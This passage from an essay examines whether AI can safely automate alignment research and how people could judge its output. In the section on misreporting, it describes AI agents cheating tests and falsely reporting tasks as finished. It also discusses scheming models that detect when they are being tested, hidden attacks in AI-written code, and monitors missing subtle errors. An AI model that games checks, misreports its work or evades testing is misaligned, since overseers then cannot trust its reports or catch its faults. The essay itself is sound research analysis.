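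A trial of feature labels would take fairly little work. The organisers could choose 400 features at random and split them randomly into two halves, so nobody could save the easy ones for the AI. A few researchers would label one half by hand, then check AI-written labels for the other half and rewrite the bad ones. They would record only their active working time, including setup. Other experts would then grade all 400 labels without knowing which method had produced them, because a faster method isn't an improvement if it lets more errors through.

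The number of features depends on how much the times vary. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the time per label, and AI changes the typical time by a factor of $r$, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about

$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{(\ln r)^2}$$

labels for each method. With $\sigma$ at 0.8, detecting a 20% saving takes about 200 labels per method. At five minutes per label by hand and four with AI, that is 30 hours of work, or about $2,100 at the $70 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid.

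An audit takes much longer than a label. If audit times were as variable as labelling times, the same precision would require 400 audits of about two hours each, or 800 hours in total. But about 42 audits would be enough to detect whether AI halves the time. The organisers would need to plant different flaws in the models, because someone who has already found a flaw can't search for it again as if it were new. In a trial of proof review, they could plant errors in some proofs, give half of the reviewers an AI's list of objections, and record the time to reach a verdict and the errors missed.

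The organisers should also ask participants how much time they think AI saved them. If safety researchers misjudge this as badly as the developers in the 2025 trial did, a team can't rely on its own impression when deciding which tasks to give to AI.

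## What happens when nobody can cheaply tell whether the research is right?

Nobody has shown that AI saves time on safety research that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Some experts find it useful to work with AI on such research, but researchers disagree about whether people could recognise good results if AI did most of the work. Better models may not resolve this, because their work could take longer to check.

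Suppose a company wants to know whether its next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. An AI reads all the audits and experiments on the model and writes a report estimating a 1% chance of scheming. The company's researchers can rerun the experiments and check the statistics. They have no comparable way to check the 1% estimate, because they can't safely release the model to find out.

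### Work that people can judge only by thinking

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In some fields, they can check whether a number, such as a benchmark score, goes up. In ordinary science, they also have to interpret results, but they can test an interpretation with another experiment. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, they can only think and argue about a claim, without ever observing whether it is right. He includes philosophy, futurism and some alignment research, such as threat models (accounts of how an AI could come to cause harm) and safety cases (arguments that a system is safe enough to use). He thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging such work, since their disagreements tend to last.

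A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to judge. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus. They are concerned about tasks without clear criteria that people also systematically misjudge. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether.

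Africa expects AI to take over a task sooner if people can easily verify the output, the task is well specified, feedback comes quickly, there is plenty of training data, and the work draws on few fields. These five properties tend to go together, so he divides alignment research into four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a clear plan | Training a sparse autoencoder on a given layer | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
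| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Possible for experiments by mid-2027, later for theory |
| Making a vague concern precise | Defining "deceptive alignment" well enough to test for it | About a twofold gain, with no big change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgement | Deciding what the field should work on | Last to be automated |

Africa tentatively expected well-scoped mathematics to lag behind experiments by six to twelve months. Claude's proofs in the sixth section suggest that he was too pessimistic. But software can check those proofs, so they give little reason to expect similar progress in the last two rows. Africa describes the quantitative evidence on making vague concerns precise as thin, and he gives none on strategic judgement. His team had not yet found the right precise questions to ask in three of its five research agendas.

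Cotton-Barratt warns that developers may become better at training aligned models than at measuring whether a model is aligned. If so, optimising their best metric could produce a worse model than following their best guess about how to train it. He thinks general AI progress will automate experiments anyway, so people who want to help should work on deciding what those experiments should measure, which he also treats as conceptual work.

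### Is judging research easier than producing it?

Leike argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that judging work is easier than producing it in most areas of life. A football fan can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and a shopper can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one. Companies spend far less time evaluating employees than the employees spend working. Researchers can also recognize and use a good idea in another laboratory's paper that they would never have had themselves.

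His closest example to alignment research is peer review at NeurIPS. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Separate committees still agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement means that only about 54% of the papers one committee accepts would also be accepted by the other. The reviews do contain information, but two committees can agree and both be wrong.

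Leike also pointed out that if people can't recognise good alignment research, human researchers have the same problem, because someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. So doing the work by hand doesn't remove the need to judge it. But Carlsmith notes that researchers often have good reason to believe a colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer, and they may not have that evidence about an AI.

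Leike described one case where checking could take longer than doing the work. If a reviewer suspects that AI-written code contains a hidden attack, she can't run it to see what happens, and rewriting the code might be quicker than finding the flaw.

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike had become more optimistic overall but reported little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria. His team at Anthropic had focused on these tasks for much of 2025 and didn't know why its methods weren't helping. He thinks this may not matter much, because AI only has to become as good as people at alignment research, and people can still read and understand work at that level. If a model is poor at judging which ideas are worth pursuing, it could try many, filter the results and replicate the most interesting ones.

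Leike adds that decisions about taste take up only a small part of researchers' time, so automating the engineering alone would help a lot. In an informal poll in late 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, which implies they thought the tools raised productivity by roughly 11% to 33%. However, a quick decision can determine whether the rest of the work is worth anything. A researcher who spends 5% of a project choosing the question may waste the other 95% if she chooses badly.

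### Using testable research to judge the rest

Carlsmith hopes that AI can do a huge amount of testable research first, and that this will give people better tools for judging conceptual work. He distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. For example, someone who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of what she knows about the professors who wrote it.

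Automated experiments could improve both kinds of judgement. They could test whether people judge an argument more accurately after hearing two AIs debate it. They could also test whether a model that is honest on tasks people can check stays honest on tasks they can't, and whether interpretability tools would reveal any dishonesty.

Carlsmith doesn't know how much these tools can do. A crowd with no physics training probably couldn't judge new work in string theory, even if someone split the job into small pieces and AIs debated each one. He is cautiously optimistic because the first goal is AI that matches top human researchers, which may not require any major conceptual advance. He thinks alignment research has a real chance of being automated safely, but calls failure "worryingly plausible".

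Researchers can most easily measure whether a tool improves people's judgement on questions with known answers, so the plan would also rely on the assumption that the tool helps equally on questions whose answers are unknown. Carlsmith acknowledges that these experiments are harder to run in areas like philosophy.

### The client who doesn't know what to ask for

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is much less hopeful. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he says that people who delegate alignment are like the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't explain why this is impossible because the client doesn't understand the subject well enough.

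Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. An interpretability team correctly finds that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. The boss is relieved and wrongly concludes that the answer can be trusted, though the predicted text may have nothing to do with whether the plan is good.

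He expects real mistakes to be subtler. People can't fix such mistakes by trial and error because they don't know anything went wrong. Better software could prevent some misunderstandings, but only if its designers know which ones to prevent.

One objection is that people often delegate work they couldn't do themselves. Wentworth thinks this succeeds mostly when the work is fairly standard and other experts can spot mistakes. Patients are easily fooled by placebos, for example, but doctors have some idea which treatments should work. A later review of his essay repeats Leike's point that correct ideas would have no advantage over wrong ones in any debate if understanding an idea weren't easier than inventing it. The reviewer still thinks delegation needs a very cautious developer who moves one step at a time and spends a long time on each proposal.

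Wentworth's argument is strongest for a new field with few experts, which describes much of alignment. It doesn't show that delegation always fails, and he says that even partial expertise helps.

### Does expertise add to AI's work or multiply it?

In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel argues that if AI will soon do most alignment research, the importance of the research people do now depends on how human and AI work combine. In an additive model, total progress is human work plus AI work. If people contribute 1 unit and AI contributes 100, doubling the human contribution raises the total from 101 to 102. In a multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's work, so doubling their understanding doubles the total.

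A commenter on the post suggests that the multiplier can even be negative. The commenter finds language models useful only for questions about something they almost know already, because they can then recognise a wrong answer. The models usually give them a series of convincing wrong answers before the right one.

Suppose an AI writes 100 threat models, of which 30 are sound. An expert accepts 27 of the sound ones and 7 of the unsound ones. If using an unsound threat model does as much harm as using a sound one does good, the expert's net benefit is 27 − 7 = 20. A novice who accepts 27 sound ones and 42 unsound ones ends up with 27 − 42 = −15. A more productive AI widens this gap. If it writes 1,000 threat models and the proportions stay the same, the expert's net benefit grows to 200 and the novice's net loss to 150.

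Another commenter would rather build better methods for overseeing AI than become a better supervisor, because everyone can use the methods. That would be the better choice if the methods work for people who don't know the subject. Wentworth's point about software design is a reason to doubt that they will.

### How research could look convincing and still be wrong

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that automated research could convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AI agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. Their argument has four main steps:

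1. Before releasing a new model, a developer needs an estimate of the chance that it is scheming. The estimate has to be accurate as well as low.
2. Researchers can't measure this chance directly. They have to decide what indirect tests show and combine the results, and people often do both badly.
3. Agents trained on people's judgements will therefore make errors, which people will find harder to spot than the errors in human research.
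4. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. In this case, the developer may release a scheming model before anyone notices.

The second step is plausible for a model that could do serious harm. It is less of a problem for current models, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Leike describes working with such models as doing alignment "on easy mode".

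The third step is the most contentious. Training rewards agents for work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", and the model could tell from the name that it is being tested. Reviewers with a lot of work to check are under pressure to hurry, and some future arguments may be too complicated for people to follow.

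Some evidence suggests that agents misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. But people caught these errors, and the experts who rejected the agents' papers in the seventh section also found the faults in them. Testing the third step properly would require giving reviewers comparable AI and human research and counting the errors they miss in each, which nobody appears to have done.

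An undetected error can also spread. If an agent designs a flawed metric and other agents spend months optimising for it, all their results will share the flaw. People designed the metrics in the studies described earlier, so those studies don't test this.

Trial and error may work better than the fourth step suggests. A developer can try a new model on low-stakes work first, and if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, some mistakes will surface while they are still easy to fix. This wouldn't help with a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm.

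If all four steps are right, the hours saved are a poor guide to whether to delegate this particular judgement. In the second section's terms, the loss from a false accept could be enormous, and nobody knows how likely one is. It doesn't follow that people would make better judgements without AI.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

The research could mislead people even if no single paper contains an error. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten could be invalid.

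Say the chance of scheming was 20% before any tests, and each paper would miss it half the time. The papers never raise false alarms, and all ten find nothing. There is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every paper finds nothing whether or not the model is scheming. If $\pi$ is the initial chance of scheming, $m$ is the chance that one paper misses it and $c$ is the chance that the theory is wrong, the chance of scheming after $n$ clean papers is

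$$\frac{\pi\left[c+(1-c)m^n\right]}{\pi\left[c+(1-c)m^n\right]+1-\pi}.$$

| Evidence, all of it clean | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten independent papers | 0.02% |
| Ten papers that share the theory | 2.5% |
| Twenty papers that share the theory | 2.4% |
| Ten that share it and one that doesn't need it | 1.2% |

A team that treats the ten papers as independent will underestimate the risk a hundredfold. Ten more papers of the same kind barely reduce the risk, while one paper that doesn't depend on the theory halves it. AI makes it easy to produce more papers of the same kind, so a developer could quickly accumulate evidence without learning much.

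In practice, nobody will know $c$, and the team may not realise that the papers share an assumption. Shared assumptions can also fail suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this wouldn't happen becomes unreliable at once. The team could base its estimate on a few key papers, but it would then have to trust whoever chose them.

Human researchers share mistaken assumptions too, as physicists did when they believed in the aether. People disagree about whether AI makes this problem worse. The studies in the eighth section found that models often make the same mistakes, and that switching to a different model family helped only a little. They used questions with known answers or a human consensus, so they are indirect evidence about conceptual research. One response is that people will keep reviewing the important results for some time and can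 change the agents' instructions when they notice a repeated mistake, but this doesn't help with mistakes they miss.

According to Africa, Carlsmith thinks people may be able to verify a safety case through several independent lines of evidence. If so, a developer could mostly assemble research that people know how to check, and would need much less strategic judgement from AI. Africa considers this an important open question. Judging by the table, a developer should probably gather different kinds of evidence before gathering more of the same kind.

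### Does skill at checkable work carry over?

If a model that is good at maths and coding is also good at judging arguments, developers could train it on tasks with clear answers and trust it on tasks without them. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. It tested how closely models' ratings of philosophical critiques matched those of a human rater, Emery Cooper. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and larger models did better than smaller ones. For instance, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4 beat Claude Opus 3.

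The dataset contains 287 positions and 763 critiques. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the formula for scoring a model on it. For a reasonably clear critique, the error is

$$0.5\,|\Delta_{\text{overall}}| + 0.2\,|\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{clarity}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{correctness}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{dead weight}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{single issue}}|$$

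where each $\Delta$ is the difference between the model's rating and the human's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that rates a critique's overall quality 0.9 when the human gave it 0.4, and agrees on everything else, has an error of 0.25.

This is some evidence that judgement improves along with other abilities. But the dataset measures agreement with a human rater, who could be wrong in the same way as the model, and rating a short critique is much easier than judging a research programme. The models also make conspicuous mistakes. In the dataset's example of a failure, a model called a critique "focused" and "devastating" and saw no ambiguity in it.

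Other evidence is mixed. Leike reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team gives job candidates. But a much newer Claude model, discussed in the seventh section, made poor decisions about which ideas to pursue in two research projects, even though it did the engineering well.

Bowkis and colleagues think models' good performance on tasks like writing is a misleading guide to how they will do on research that is hard to check, because people can reliably judge writing and so can train models to do it well. They discuss training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model may only learn to predict the results of flawed tests. And people can't confirm that it has learned to design better tests unless they can judge the new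 ones, which was the original problem.

They suggest two ways to study this using cases where the answers are known. One is to give people tasks that they can't judge but experts can, and see whether AI help brings them closer to the experts' verdicts. The other is to give agents the notes and code from a completed research project that is too recent to be in their training data, and compare how the agents continue it with what the researchers did.

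### When a better model takes longer to check

A newer model can be right more often and still save less time. Suppose a threat model takes 40 hours to write by hand. An AI's version takes 10 hours to set up and check and is usable half the time, so the expected total is 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30 hours. A newer model's version is usable 80% of the time, but its arguments are longer and less familiar, so setup and checking take 35 hours. The expected total is 35 + 0.2 × 40 = 43 hours, three more than writing it by hand. To break even, the newer model's version would have to be usable 87.5% of the time, compared with 25% for the older model's.

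The newer model is an improvement only if the added checking time is less than the time saved on redoing failures. If the chance of a usable output rises by $\Delta p$ and the checking time by $\Delta V$, this means

$$\Delta V < H\,\Delta p.$$

Here the right-hand side is 40 × 0.3 = 12 hours. If setup and checking rise from 10 hours to 22, the two models are equally useful. Above 32 hours, the newer model is worse than no AI.

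The number of missed errors can also rise, even when a newer model makes fewer errors. Suppose the older model gets 50 of every 100 threat models wrong and a reviewer misses a fifth of those, so ten bad threat models get past her. If the newer model gets only 20 wrong, but its errors are subtler and she misses three fifths of them, 12 get past her.

A team could avoid this loop by keeping the older model or asking the newer one for simpler work, but that may stop being possible if the research gets harder. Bowkis and colleagues expect the research to get harder because more capable models can misbehave in more ways, and researchers have to rule out each one. Agents that have done a lot of research may also learn to sense which ideas are promising without being able to explain why, as experienced scientists do. People would then have to trust the agents' choices or give up much of the speed.

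Better models could also make their work easier to check by explaining it more clearly or dividing it into claims that people can test separately. Software can check a formal proof, however long it is, so people only have to check the statement being proved. Safety cases have no equivalent software.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one agent condense a large body of research into a few new papers. A second agent would read only those papers and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and its accuracy would be the score. People would have much less to read, but a mistake shared across the original research could remain in the new papers.

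No published study appears to have timed people checking conceptual research from successive generations of models. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could be adapted to do this, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. Repeating it with newer agents, and recording the errors missed and the hours spent, would show whether checking is getting easier or harder.
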